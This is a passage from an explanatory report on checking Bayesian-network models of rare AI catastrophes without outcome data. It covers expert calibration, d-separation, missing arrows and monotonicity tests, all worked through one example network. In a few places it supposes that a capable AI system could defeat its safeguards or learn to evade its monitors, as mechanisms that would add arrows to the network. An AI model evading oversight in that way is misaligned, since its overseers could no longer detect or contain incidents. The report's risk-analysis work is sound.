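independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two. A team that already has five AI researchers would therefore gain more from one person with a different background, such as an emergency planner who has managed several simultaneous failures, than from another ten AI researchers.

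It also matters whether experts give their views before or after seeing other people's. On the BARD platform, analysts must submit their own attempt at each step before they can see anyone else's. They work under pseudonyms, which reduces automatic deference to senior people, and a facilitator assembles the group's version. Nicholson and colleagues regard this deliberation as further validation, but after the first attempt analysts can read and even copy one another's work. If six of eight analysts draw an arrow from C to R in their private drafts, that is better evidence for the arrow than unanimous support after a discussion, so a team should keep the drafts.

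Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the whole BARD system with 256 participants. They randomly assigned 58 people to work alone with ordinary office software and the rest to 25 BARD teams of six to nine members. The BARD teams scored higher on all three reasoning problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the scores of people working alone. These effects are very large, but the experiment could not separate the benefit of teamwork from that of the software and training.

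The problems also included the relevant probabilities, so each had an agreed answer. The result shows that BARD teams draw better conclusions from probabilities they are given, but nobody can supply probabilities for a rare catastrophe with the same confidence.

### Rivals and altered networks

When a subject has too few experts for two panels, Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest assigning different experts to different parts of the network, asking experts whether the model would apply outside their own field, or asking them to assess their answers from a rival's perspective. An expert who had put the success rate of the response at 0.9 might realise that a critic would ask whether any of the successes involved a dangerous system. Taking a rival's perspective gives experts permission to attack their own work and can bring out doubts they had set aside, but it cannot supply facts they don't know.

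The simulation Turing test demands more of experts than a request for approval does, because they have to pick out the elicited network from altered versions. In ordinary simulation work, experts try to tell the model's output from records of the real system, but here the elicited network takes the place of those records. The experts either pick one network from the whole set or compare the versions in pairs. Five versions make ten pairs and ten make 45, so comparing pairs soon becomes tiring.

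Suppose five outside reviewers each see five versions of the example network. If they were all guessing, at least three would pick the elicited version about 6% of the time, and at least four less than 1% of the time. Four correct choices would therefore be good evidence that the network matches these experts' shared understanding of the subject, even if that understanding is wrong.

The panel's wrong choices can be more useful than the correct ones. If most of the panel prefers an altered version that has an arrow from C to R, the modeller knows which assumption to reconsider. This works only if the altered versions contain plausible mistakes that would change P(H). The panel would easily reject versions with absurd probabilities, so the modeller would learn nothing from the test.

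### Checking the content item by item

Researchers who design questionnaires measure an item's relevance by asking each reviewer to rate it from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The item's score is the share of reviewers who gave it a 3 or 4. *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)* used 23 nursing experts who had not helped to write the questionnaire, and kept items that scored at least 0.78. With a panel of five, a node in the example network would need a 3 or 4 from at least four reviewers to pass. But reviewers rate only the items they are shown, so all five nodes could get perfect scores even if a sixth was missing.

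To look for missing factors, the modeller needs a list from a source other than the experts. The comparison with published lists in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* also showed how each missing factor had been left out. The builders never mentioned early menopause as a risk factor for fracture, which looks like a gap in their knowledge. They mentioned smoking and obesity for infection but ranked them too low to include, a judgment they could defend. Sleep disturbance was in the network but had no link to cancer, which may have been an oversight.

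Asking the five outside specialists what was missing was less productive. They reached no consensus on any additional factor, even though the published lists contained several. People recognise an omission on a list more easily than they think of it unprompted, so reviewers should probably see such a list after they have made their own suggestions.

An omission isn't always a fault; Pitchforth and Mengersen point out that machine learning researchers try to remove as many nodes and arrows as they can without losing explanatory power. For each factor on the list but not in the network, the modeller can check whether adding it would noticeably change P(H) or a decision that depends on that probability. The modeller should also examine any relation in the network that appears in no publication, since it could be an original insight or a mistake.

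A perfect match with the literature doesn't prove that a network is complete, because the literature contains only what somebody has already thought of. The example network describes one system for one year, and it has no node for several systems failing together. Suppose 100 systems run for a year. If they fail independently, the probability of ten or more serious incidents is about one in 50,000. But if they are copies of one model, the dangerous capability may be present in all of them or none, and the safeguards may hold for all or fail for all. In that case, the capability will be present and the safeguards will fail everywhere in 6% of years, leading to about 20 incidents each time, so the probability of ten or more rises to 6%, or one in 17.

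The network for a single system still has the same table entries and the same 0.01876 probability of an incident, so a reviewer who checked every entry would find no error. But 20 incidents at once might overwhelm the people responding to them. If the response always fails in years when that happens and works as before in all others, the yearly probability that a given system causes a catastrophe nearly quadruples, from 0.000356 to 0.00133. A list of factors compiled from accidents with single systems would not reveal that the network leaves out simultaneous incidents.

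Reviewers may find such gaps more easily if they describe ways a catastrophe could happen and then try to trace each one through the diagram. For instance, a faulty update that disables the safeguards on every copy cannot be traced through the example network. When further reviewers stop producing scenarios that don't fit, this group has run out of ideas, which is some reassurance but doesn't prove that the network is complete.

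### Testing the experts themselves

A modeller can test the experts on questions with known answers instead of asking them to judge the network. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. The questions come from the experts' own field, and the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: a low, a middle and a high one, which the expert thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

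If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, the true values should fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The mismatch over N questions is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the observed shares and the pᵢ are the expected ones. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the approximate probability that someone with perfectly realistic uncertainty would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts obtain it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

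For example, two experts each answer 20 questions. For the first, the true values fall into the intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so the accuracy score is 1. The second is overconfident and gives ranges that are too narrow, so the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The mismatch is 12.4 and the accuracy score is 0.006. A second measure, called information, is higher for narrower ranges, and an expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by the information. Even if the overconfident expert's answers are twice as informative, the first expert receives almost 99% of the total weight. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a chosen cutoff receive no weight.

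Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies that used the Classical Model between 2006 and 2015. Weighting experts by their scores did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33, but this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, a flaw called criterion contamination. A fairer test set the weights using 80% of the questions and compared the two methods on the rest. Weighting by score did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

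So the scores do identify something lasting about the experts, but the advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about three quarters as high. Someone worried about underestimating a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives.

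The held-out questions in these studies also had known answers, so the record shows that skill carries over from one answerable question to another in the same field. For the example network, analysts could test experts on how many serious incidents occurred in some set of systems last year, but not on how often a failed response to such an incident led to a catastrophe, because there are no cases to count. Long familiarity with incident reports may help an expert do well on the first question but is little help with the second. If the true probability of a catastrophe after a failed response is 0.5 instead of 0.10, P(H) is 0.0011, about three times the network's figure, yet the expert's score on incident questions would be the same. The scores also measure only how well experts estimate quantities, so an expert could answer every question well and still leave out the possibility of many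 systems failing together.

Caley and colleagues note that taxonomy and parts of medicine may offer no questions with known answers for calibrating experts, and they propose that other experts rate them instead. They also cite research in which experts' level of expertise, whether self-assessed or estimated by researchers from simple measures, did not necessarily predict their performance well. Where suitable questions do exist, a poor score is more informative than a good one about how far to trust an expert's estimate for a rare event. If an expert's 90% ranges miss 8 of 20 known values, there is good reason to distrust that expert's range for a catastrophe.

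## Can the structure be checked without data?

An expert who estimates probabilities well can still leave an arrow out of the diagram, and reviewers can easily miss the omission because they look at the arrows that are drawn. But leaving two nodes unconnected also makes a claim about the world. A modeller can list these claims and ask subject experts to check them before anyone has collected outcome data.

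### Missing arrows as claims

Leaving an arrow out of a network is a strong assumption, because it sets the direct effect to exactly zero. Drawing an arrow from C (a dangerous capability) to I (a serious incident) assumes very little, since C could raise or lower the probability of I by any amount. For this reason, Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, recommend that researchers generally assume an arrow between any two variables and justify the ones they omit. In their review of causal diagrams in health research, the median diagram had 46% of the possible arrows. The example network has four out of ten, so it assumes that six direct effects are exactly zero.

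Modellers use a rule called d-separation to work out what the missing arrows imply. They trace every path between two nodes, ignoring which way the arrows point, and check whether anything blocks it. In a chain such as C → I → H, knowing I blocks the path, so C gives no further information about H by that route. In a fork, one node has arrows to two others, and knowing that node blocks the path between them. For example, if C had an arrow to R (a successful response) as well as to I, knowing C would block the path between I and R through C. In a collider, such as C → I ← S, two arrows meet at one node, and the path stays closed until someone learns I or anything downstream of it. Two nodes with no open path between them are independent, whatever numbers the tables contain.

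The rule for colliders surprises many people. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, explain it with a university that admits students either for their ability or because their parents donate. Even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the population, they are related among admitted students. A student with rich parents is less likely to have high ability, since a donation may explain the admission.

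*d-Separation* (2013), the online reissue of a 1990 paper by Geiger, Verma and Pearl, gives an efficient algorithm that finds every independence implied by a diagram, so nobody has to trace the paths by hand. The modeller then turns the results into plain questions for experts. *Customised Structural Elicitation* shows how one question can expose a mistake in a diagram of food insecurity in American neighbourhoods. Disposable income and government benefits both affected food insecurity, but no arrow joined them. If the modeller asks whether knowing a neighbourhood's income would help predict its benefits, an expert may realise that income determines who is eligible, and the modeller can add the missing arrow.

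For the example network, the six missing arrows lead to these questions:

| Missing arrow | Question for the expert | Why the answer might be yes |
|---|---|---|
| C and S | Does knowing whether a system has the capability help you predict whether its safeguards hold? | A more capable system may find ways around them, or its developer may guard it more closely |
| C and R | Does it help you predict whether a response would succeed? | Incidents with dangerous systems may spread too fast to contain |
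| S and R | Does knowing whether the safeguards held help you predict whether a response would succeed? | A careless organisation may be bad at both |
| I and R | Does knowing whether an incident occurred help you predict whether a response would succeed? | The causes of the incident may also have weakened the response team |
| C and H | For two incidents with equally successful responses, does the capability make a catastrophe more likely? | "Serious incident" covers a wide range, and dangerous systems may cause the worst ones |
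| S and H | For two such incidents, does it matter whether the safeguards held? | Safeguards that fail to prevent an incident may still limit the damage |

Pitchforth and Mengersen classify d-separation analysis as a test of reliability because modellers often use it only to check that a diagram is internally consistent. Asking experts who did not draw the diagram whether its implied conditional independences hold is a stronger test, because their answers can contradict the diagram.

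Arrows between parts of a network built by different people are probably the easiest to miss. Mahoney and Laskey, who divided their large military models into modules, warned that modellers must verify the assumption that the modules are largely independent. If security engineers supply C, S and I while emergency planners supply R, both groups may fail to consider an arrow from C to R.

### The cost of one missing arrow

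Suppose an expert answers yes to the question about C and S, and says that safeguards hold in only half of the years in which a system has the capability. To keep the overall figure at 0.8, they must hold in about 92.9% of the other years, since 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.929 = 0.8. The probability of an incident then becomes:

| C | S | Probability without the arrow | Probability with the arrow | Probability of an incident | Product, with the arrow |
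|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03000 |
| yes | yes | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00300 |
| no | no | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00050 |
| no | yes | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.00065 |

P(I) rises from 0.01876 to about 0.0342, and P(H) from 0.000356 to 0.00065, or one catastrophe in about 1,540 system-years. The overall probabilities of C, S and R do not change, and neither do the four entries in the table for I.

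Another expert might also answer yes, but for the opposite reason, that developers guard their most dangerous systems best. If safeguards hold in 95% of years with the capability and about 74% of years without it, the overall probability that they hold is again 0.8, but P(I) falls to 0.0111. The modeller therefore needs to ask whether safeguards are more or less likely to hold in years with the capability, as well as whether the two are related.

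Before asking an expert about an arrow, a modeller can also calculate how much it could change P(I). With P(C) fixed at 0.3 and P(S) at 0.8, the worst case is that safeguards fail only in years with the capability, which gives P(I) = 0.0427. The best case is that they never fail in those years, which gives 0.0085. This fivefold range makes it worth asking an expert about C and S. In a larger network, such limits can help the modeller decide which pairs of nodes to ask about first. A diagram with 12 nodes and 29 arrows, the medians in the review by Tennant and colleagues, has 37 pairs without an arrow.

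Some missing arrows cause a different problem by distorting a node's overall probability. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2020 result by the economist Ran Spiegler that people who fit a wrong diagram to accurate data still get the overall probability of every node right if their diagram joins every pair of nodes that share a child. The example network does not join C and S, which are both parents of I, or I and R, which are both parents of H. Omitting an arrow from C to S or from C to R hides a relationship within one of these pairs, so it can distort P(H).

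A missing arrow from C to H need not change P(H), provided the table for H has the correct averages over all incidents. But it can make the network wrong about the effects of policies. Suppose only incidents involving the dangerous capability can become catastrophes. Removing the capability would then remove the whole risk, but the example network would still show 15% of it remaining.

### How well people judge independence

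The questions work only if experts can answer them, and there is evidence that people find this kind of judgment difficult. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, notes that more than a dozen studies have found that people treat two quantities as related even when the causal story they have just learned makes them independent. In Rehder's own experiment, 112 undergraduates learned about an invented system, such as an economy, in which one cause had two effects and both effects contributed to a fourth factor. Once the students knew the state of the first cause, learning about one of its effects should not have changed their estimate for the other, but the estimate changed by an average of 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

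The error almost disappeared (2.5 points) when one of the four relations was preventive, meaning that the cause made its effect less likely. Rehder's explanation is that people start from situations that fit all the relations, with every factor present or every factor absent, and consider too few others. Earlier experiments also mixed ordinary and preventive causes, but some situations still fitted all the relations. In those experiments, people made the opposite error and treated independent factors as if they tended to exclude each other.

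The example network has this kind of mixture, because the capability makes incidents more likely and safeguards make them less likely. If experts reason as the students did, they may think that dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards go together even if the two are unrelated. If they then answered "yes", the modeller would add an unwarranted arrow that nearly doubles P(H). The evidence is indirect because the students, unlike experts, were reasoning about unfamiliar systems.

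Some of these apparent errors may also be sensible. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a diagram where jogging improves fitness and causes weight loss. Someone who knows whether a person jogs may still think that fitness predicts weight loss, because cycling, which the diagram leaves out, affects both. They also describe an experiment by Park and Sloman in which two effects of a common cause came about through the same mechanism or different ones. Learning that one effect was absent lowered people's estimate for the other by 9.3 points when the mechanism was shared and by 3.1 when it was not.

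Whenever an expert answers "yes", the modeller should therefore ask how the connection works. If the expert can describe a mechanism, such as a system that learns to evade its monitors, that is a reason to draw an arrow or add a node. Experts should also find it easier to compare two concrete cases that differ in only one respect, as in the last two rows of the table of questions, than to judge independence in the abstract.

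Language models may be less prone to this error than people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that, unlike people, most of the models it tested treated independent causes as independent. But software can already identify the independences a diagram implies without mistakes, and it is harder to tell whether they hold in the real system.

### Published accounts and rival structures

The literature can supply some of the answers, but modellers seldom say where their arrows come from. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 causal diagrams from four journals. Only 11 had citations for their arrows, and 50 had no stated evidence. Researchers use these diagrams to decide which variables to adjust for in a statistical analysis, not to forecast rare events, but a risk model's structure is just as hard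 to check when nobody has recorded the reasons for it.

Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, propose building the diagram from published studies. *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* followed their protocol. Two reviewers independently extracted arrows from each study's statistically significant findings, then merged overlapping concepts and combined the results into one diagram. The method leaves a record that others can check. However, a study too small to find an effect contributes no arrow, and neither does a pair of factors that nobody has studied. A literature search is therefore better for finding arrows the experts missed than for justifying their decisions to leave arrows out.

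Modellers can instead start with every arrow and remove those they can rule out. *Systematic Review of Forensic Mental Health Patients on Conditional Discharge* drew arrows in both directions between all the factors it studied, then deleted the impossible ones. With all ten arrows, the example network would need 31 table entries instead of 11. Adding only the disputed arrows and comparing the resulting networks is more practical. In all the versions below, the overall probabilities of C, S and R are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

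| Structure | P(I) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0188 | 0.00036 |
| Arrow from C to S, with dangerous systems better guarded | 0.0111 | 0.00021 |
| Arrow from C to S, with dangerous systems harder to guard | 0.0342 | 0.00065 |
| Arrow from C to R, with dangerous incidents harder to contain | 0.0188 | 0.00064 |
| Arrows from C to S and C to R, with dangerous systems harder both to guard and to contain | 0.0342 | 0.00123 |

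The highest P(H) is about six times the lowest. If a regulator's limit were one catastrophe in 2,000 system-years, or 0.0005, the first two networks would pass and the other three would fail. The regulator could not tell this from the original figure of 0.000356 alone. If the experts cannot agree on a structure, reporting the whole range is more honest than choosing one network and describing only the uncertainty in its probabilities.

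### Tests with partial data

The rival networks also make different predictions about things that are much easier to observe than catastrophes. In years when a system has the capability, the original network predicts that safeguards fail 20% of the time, while the network in which dangerous systems are harder to guard predicts 50%. Suppose auditors examine 40 systems and find failed safeguards in 6 of the 12 that have the capability and in 2 of the 28 that do not. If capability and safeguard failure were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 such audits. The audit can provide this evidence even if none of the 40 systems has had an incident, whereas counting incidents would typically take close to 600 system-years to favour the right network by 20 to 1.

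The auditors should not sample from a database of incidents, because I is a collider. Suppose C and S are independent, and use the noisy-OR figure of 0.029, instead of 0.20, for the chance of an incident when the capability is present and the safeguards fail. Among incidents, safeguards would have failed in 26% of cases with the capability and 71% of cases without it. A reader of the database could wrongly conclude that developers guard dangerous systems better. With the original 0.20, there is no distortion, because the capability makes an incident 20 times as likely whether or not the safeguards hold.

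Tests of this kind are rare. None of the 234 articles that Tennant and colleagues reviewed reported checking its diagram against its data. *Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children* later reported 165 tests of independences implied by two versions of its diagram. Four tests were weakly significant, and the researchers added no arrows. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5% threshold. This is reassuring to the extent that the study was large enough to detect the links being tested.

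Even good diagrams can fail many such tests. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) checked three diagrams that they had good reason to think were right. The data contradicted 8% of the implied independences for protein signalling, 50% for car fuel consumption and 22% for cloud computing services. Hidden common causes and imperfect statistical tests can both produce contradictions, so the raw count is hard to interpret.

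Eulig and colleagues shuffle the names of the nodes many times and count how often a shuffled diagram has as few contradictions as the original. All three diagrams had fewer contradictions than at least 95% of their shuffled versions. Diagrams from simulated experts who knew the arrows among only 80% of the nodes did not, on average, reach that standard. Eulig and colleagues call a diagram that passes this test "corroborated (but not verified)".

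The test suits larger networks with plenty of data. The five names in the example network can be arranged in 120 ways, two of which give the original diagram because C and S are interchangeable. If there are no records for H, only four nodes and 24 arrangements remain. Two out of 24 is 8.3%, so even a perfect diagram could not meet the 5% standard. For a small network about an event that has never happened, testing the important independences one at a time, as in the audit, is better.

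### Different diagrams with the same independences

Data on independence cannot always show which way an arrow points. Ambuehl and colleagues give the general rule, which Verma and Pearl proved in 1990: two diagrams imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders with unjoined parents. In the original example network, however, the two colliders fix the direction of all four arrows, so no other diagram of the five nodes implies the same set of independences.

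Adding an arrow between C and S removes one of those colliders, and six diagrams then have the same implications. In four of them, an incident causes the capability, the state of the safeguards or both, which the order of events rules out. The other two differ in the direction of the arrow between C and S. It might run from C to S because capable systems defeat their safeguards, or from S to C because the safeguards include keeping dangerous material out of the training data. With suitable probability tables, both diagrams give the same probability for every combination of states.

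The two arrow directions imply different effects of an intervention. Suppose a government could make safeguards hold in every year. If the arrow runs from C to S, this would reduce P(I) from 0.0342 to 0.0067. If it runs from S to C, better safeguards would also make the capability rarer, and P(I) would fall to 0.0046. Experts who know the mechanism can choose between the two directions. Researchers could also test the direction by strengthening the safeguards on some systems and checking whether the capability became less common. A common cause, such as a developer with too little money for safety work, could also link C and S, and would need its own node.

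### Feedback

Some mechanisms do not fit into the diagram because a Bayesian network cannot contain loops. A developer may strengthen its safeguards after a serious incident and relax them after a quiet year. Safeguards also affect incidents, so adding an arrow from I back to S would create a loop. The experts in *Customised Structural Elicitation* ran into the same problem. Food insecurity damages health, but illness also reduces income, which makes food insecurity worse. *Customised Structural Elicitation* notes that a common response is to leave out the arrow that would complete the loop.

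The usual alternative is to unroll the network over time, with a separate copy of each node for each period. An arrow can then run from this year's incident to next year's safeguards without forming a loop. Suppose that safeguards hold with probability 0.95 in the year after an incident and 0.7 in the year after a quiet one, and that a system either has the capability in both years or lacks it in both. The probability of an incident in the second year is then 0.0240, more than a quarter higher than in the first, whereas the single-year network would give 0.01876 for every year. The probability rises because the first year is quiet more than 98% of the time, so complacency after quiet years has far more effect than the large improvement in safeguards after incidents.

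Unrolling requires more judgments from the experts, who must now say how each year affects the next. The modeller also has to choose the length of a period. With yearly periods, the network still cannot represent a developer tightening its safeguards within days of an incident, in time to prevent another one that year.

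## What do extreme inputs and other behaviour tests reveal?

Once a network has its structure and probability tables, the modeller can run it on chosen inputs and check whether the outputs make sense. These behaviour tests come last in the framework of Pitchforth and Mengersen. They can be done without records of the target event, but they need someone who knows how the real system would respond.

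### Four kinds of behaviour test

An extreme-conditions test sets inputs to their limits, where the correct output should be easiest to determine. For example, if no passengers arrive at the airport, the network must give a probability of 1 that the airport processes none. A direct test examines one pair of nodes or a small part of the network, while an indirect test examines the whole network.

A direct test of the example network could set I (a serious incident) to "no" and check that the probability of H (a catastrophe) is zero. An indirect test could set the dangerous capability to absent and the safeguards to holding. An incident then has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a catastrophe with probability 0.019, so P(H) is 0.000019. If the capability is present and both the safeguards and the response fail, P(H) is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

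Qualitative features analysis is broader. The modeller writes down the pattern they expect under a hypothesis, such as a probability that rises, falls or stays the same, and compares it with the network's output. Suppose an expert expects incidents with dangerous systems to be harder to contain. Setting C (the capability) to "yes" should then lower the probability of a successful response (R), but it stays at exactly 0.9 because the network has no arrow from C to R.

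A monotonicity check tests whether making an input worse ever lowers the risk. The modeller changes one input at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for every combination of the other inputs' states. With n two-state inputs this takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, or 12 for the three inputs C, S and R. The example network passes all 12.

A behaviour sensitivity test compares the results of a sensitivity analysis with the real system or with another model. Even without the comparison, the analysis helps the modeller decide which numbers need the most accurate estimates, as Kleemann notes in *An expert-based ecosystem services assessment under land use and land cover changes* (2018). For the example network, changing one input and leaving the others at their usual probabilities gives:

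| Input | P(H) in the better state | P(H) in the worse state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, dangerous capability | 0.00005 | 0.00106 | 20 |
| S, safeguards | 0.00013 | 0.00127 | 10 |
| R, response | 0.00019 | 0.00188 | 10 |

The capability matters most when factors are ranked by the ratio, but a failed response leads to the highest risk. An expert asked only "Which factor matters most?" could therefore agree or disagree with the same network, depending on how they understand the question. Table entries also differ in how much they affect P(H). Doubling the 0.20 in the table for I raises P(H) by 64%, while doubling the 0.001 raises it by 3%.

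### Who knows the right answer at the extremes

Nobody disputes the answer for an empty airport, but the closest equivalent in the example network, that no incident means no catastrophe, is an assumption. An expert might object that harm could build up gradually without any single serious incident. If so, the network is missing a path to H.

When a system has no dangerous capability and its safeguards work, the network's annual probability of catastrophe is 0.000019, or about one catastrophe in 53,000 system-years. Most experts would probably say that the risk should be "very small", which fits one in 5,000 as well as one in five million. Records are easiest to collect for harmless systems because they are common, but ruling out a risk higher than the network's figure with 95% confidence would still take about 158,000 independent system-years without a catastrophe.

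The dangerous extreme is even harder to check, because nobody has experience of it. If an expert considers a catastrophe almost certain when everything fails, and the network gives it a probability of 0.02, the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 50, and no record can show which is closer to the truth. The same problem arises with inputs beyond the range of past measurements, such as a perfect score on a capability benchmark.

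Expected answers can also be uncertain in more ordinary settings. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) tested a software company's network on walkthrough cases, but the "right" answers were the company's own expectations rather than observed outcomes.

### Checking the direction of every effect

Experts often find it easier to judge whether an input raises or lowers a probability than to judge the probability itself. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2012; first presented in 2004) formally defines two kinds of monotonicity. A network is monotone "in distribution" if higher inputs never make higher values of the output less likely. It is monotone "in mode" if higher inputs never lower the most likely value of the output. The second definition is useless for testing a rare event. In the example network,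 "no catastrophe" is the most likely outcome for every combination of inputs, so the network would pass however wrong its probability tables were, as long as a catastrophe stayed unlikely.

Fully checking a network with 20 two-state inputs requires more than ten million comparisons, and van der Gaag and colleagues proved that the general problem is intractable. Their shortcut gives each arrow a sign: plus if the parent always makes the child more likely, minus if it always makes the child less likely, and a question mark if the effect depends on other parents. Signs multiply along a path. If two paths connect the same nodes, a plus and a minus combine into a question mark.

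In the example network, the arrows from C to I and from I to H are both plus, so the capability can only raise P(H). If developers guard dangerous systems better, the network gains a plus arrow from C to S. The arrow from S to I is minus, so the capability now raises the risk by one path and lowers it by another, and the modeller has to calculate the probabilities instead of using the shortcut. If safeguards hold in 95% of years with the capability and 74% of years without it, the probability of an incident is 0.029 with the capability and 0.0034 without it, so the network is still monotone.

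Van der Gaag and colleagues tried the shortcut on a network that determines the stage of oesophageal cancer. The network takes 23 test results as inputs, and medical knowledge gave an expected direction for 21. The method confirmed 19 of these and could not decide on the other two, which both turned out to violate the expected direction. An earlier evaluation on 156 patients had found the network about 85% accurate but wrong for one particular class of patients, and the violations explained those errors. This is good evidence that a directional check can find faults that matter in practice, although it comes from a single network whose weakness was already known.

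### Asking experts about the violations

A violation can mean that the network is wrong or that the experts' rule was too simple. To find out which, van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008), in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, took the violations to specialists who had not built the network. The network estimated whether a pig had classical swine fever, and had 42 variables and more than 2,400 probabilities, all supplied by two experts.

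The team varied five signs of illness and set all the others to their healthy values, which gave 32 combinations and 80 comparisons. In four comparisons, adding abnormal faeces to a group of signs that included an unsteady gait and general illness lowered the probability of swine fever. The largest drop was from 0.017 to 0.014, which an expert reading the outputs could easily have missed.

Two independent vets then saw pairs of short case descriptions, without any probabilities, and said which pig was more likely to have the disease. Both said that abnormal faeces should raise the probability, and that abnormal faeces together with an unsteady gait pointed especially to swine fever. According to the vets, the network was therefore wrong in all four cases. Each vet had to make only four judgments instead of 80, but the method assumed that the 76 comparisons in the expected direction were right.

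The vets also warned that diagnosis of infectious animal disease is not always monotone, and they easily thought of counterexamples. The same can be true of AI risk. In the two-year version of the example network, safeguards hold with probability 0.95 after an incident and 0.7 after a quiet year. For a system known to have the dangerous capability, an incident this year lowers the probability of one next year from 0.074 to 0.029, because the developer tightens its safeguards. If nobody knows whether the system has the capability, an incident raises next year's probability slightly, from 0.0240 to 0.0261, because it is evidence of the capability. Both results follow from the experts' beliefs, so a modeller who treated the first as an error and changed the network to remove it would make the network worse.

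In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) describe a similar puzzle in a network for assessing nuclear safety software. They ran the network on 15 sets of evidence, arranged roughly from least to most favourable. At the first step towards better evidence, the probability that the system's specification was "awful" rose from 15% to 46%. They noted that such a rise might come from an error in the network's probability tables or be a real but unexpected consequence of the expert's beliefs.

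Their published figures suggest a harmless explanation, that the better evidence made the specification's problems easier to identify without making them more likely. "Awful" meant that the specification clearly had unresolved problems, and "unsatisfactory" meant that it seemed to have problems that were hard to identify, so the states probably did not form a simple scale from bad to good. Their combined probability fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.5%.

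Software can search for violations automatically, as Littlewood and colleagues suggested. Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender (2014), in *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks*, warn that violations can appear even in carefully engineered networks, and offer a faster algorithm for finding them. But automated checks differ in what they count as a violation. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) looks for three consecutive values of an input at which the prediction goes from high to low and back to high, or from low to high and back to low. A network with every effect reversed would pass this check, as would any network whose inputs have only two states.

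Some modellers build the expected directions into the network from the start. In *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints*, Feelders and van der Gaag use experts' views on these directions to constrain the probability tables learned from data. This may well improve the tables, but the network then satisfies the constraints by construction, so testing it against them would be criterion contamination.

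### Planted errors in the example network

Deliberately adding mistakes to a network shows which ones these tests can detect. In the table, a violation is a comparison in which a worse input lowers P(H).

| Planted error | P(H) | Violations in 12 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00036 | 0 |
| 0.20 and 0.02 swapped in the table for I | 0.00097 | 2 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 swapped in the table for I | 0.00043 | 2 |
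| 0.10 and 0.01 swapped in the table for H | 0.00171 | 4 |
| 0.002 typed instead of 0.02 in the table for I | 0.00027 | 0 |
| Both catastrophe probabilities divided by ten | 0.00004 | 0 |

Monotonicity checks are good at finding swapped entries. If 0.20 and 0.02 are swapped, failed safeguards make an incident ten times less likely when the capability is present, which any expert would reject. Of the six possible swaps in the table for I, five cause a violation. The sixth, which swaps 0.01 and 0.02, changes P(H) by only 5%.

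Testing only the extreme cases could miss the swap of 0.20 and 0.02. The swap leaves P(H) at 0.000019 in the safest case and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.002 in the most dangerous one. P(H) is still about 100 times as high in the most dangerous case, so an expert who expects only that it should be much higher there would be satisfied.

The modeller also has to hold the other inputs fixed, or the test can miss an error. With 0.01 and 0.001 swapped, failed safeguards wrongly lower the risk for systems without the capability. But if C is left at its usual probabilities, failed safeguards still appear to raise P(H), from 0.00025 to 0.00115, because the correct entries for systems with the capability outweigh the wrong ones.

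Fixing every input hides missing arrows between those inputs. In the previous section, adding arrows from C to S and from C to R raised P(H) from 0.00036 to 0.00123. Those arrows change how often the bad combinations occur, but not the probability of H once C, S and R are all known. The networks with and without the arrows therefore give identical outputs for all eight combinations and identical results in all 12 comparisons. To reveal the difference, the modeller must set C alone and ask an expert whether S and R should change.

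### Errors of scale

Dividing both catastrophe probabilities by ten makes the risk ten times too low without causing a single violation. The reason is simple. If the modeller multiplies both entries by some number k, then for every combination of inputs

P(H | C, S, R) = k × the original value

Multiplying every output by the same positive number k keeps the outputs in the same order and leaves an output of zero at zero. It also leaves the ratios of 20, 10 and 10 in the sensitivity test unchanged. Tests that use only directions, zeros and ratios therefore give the same result for every positive k.

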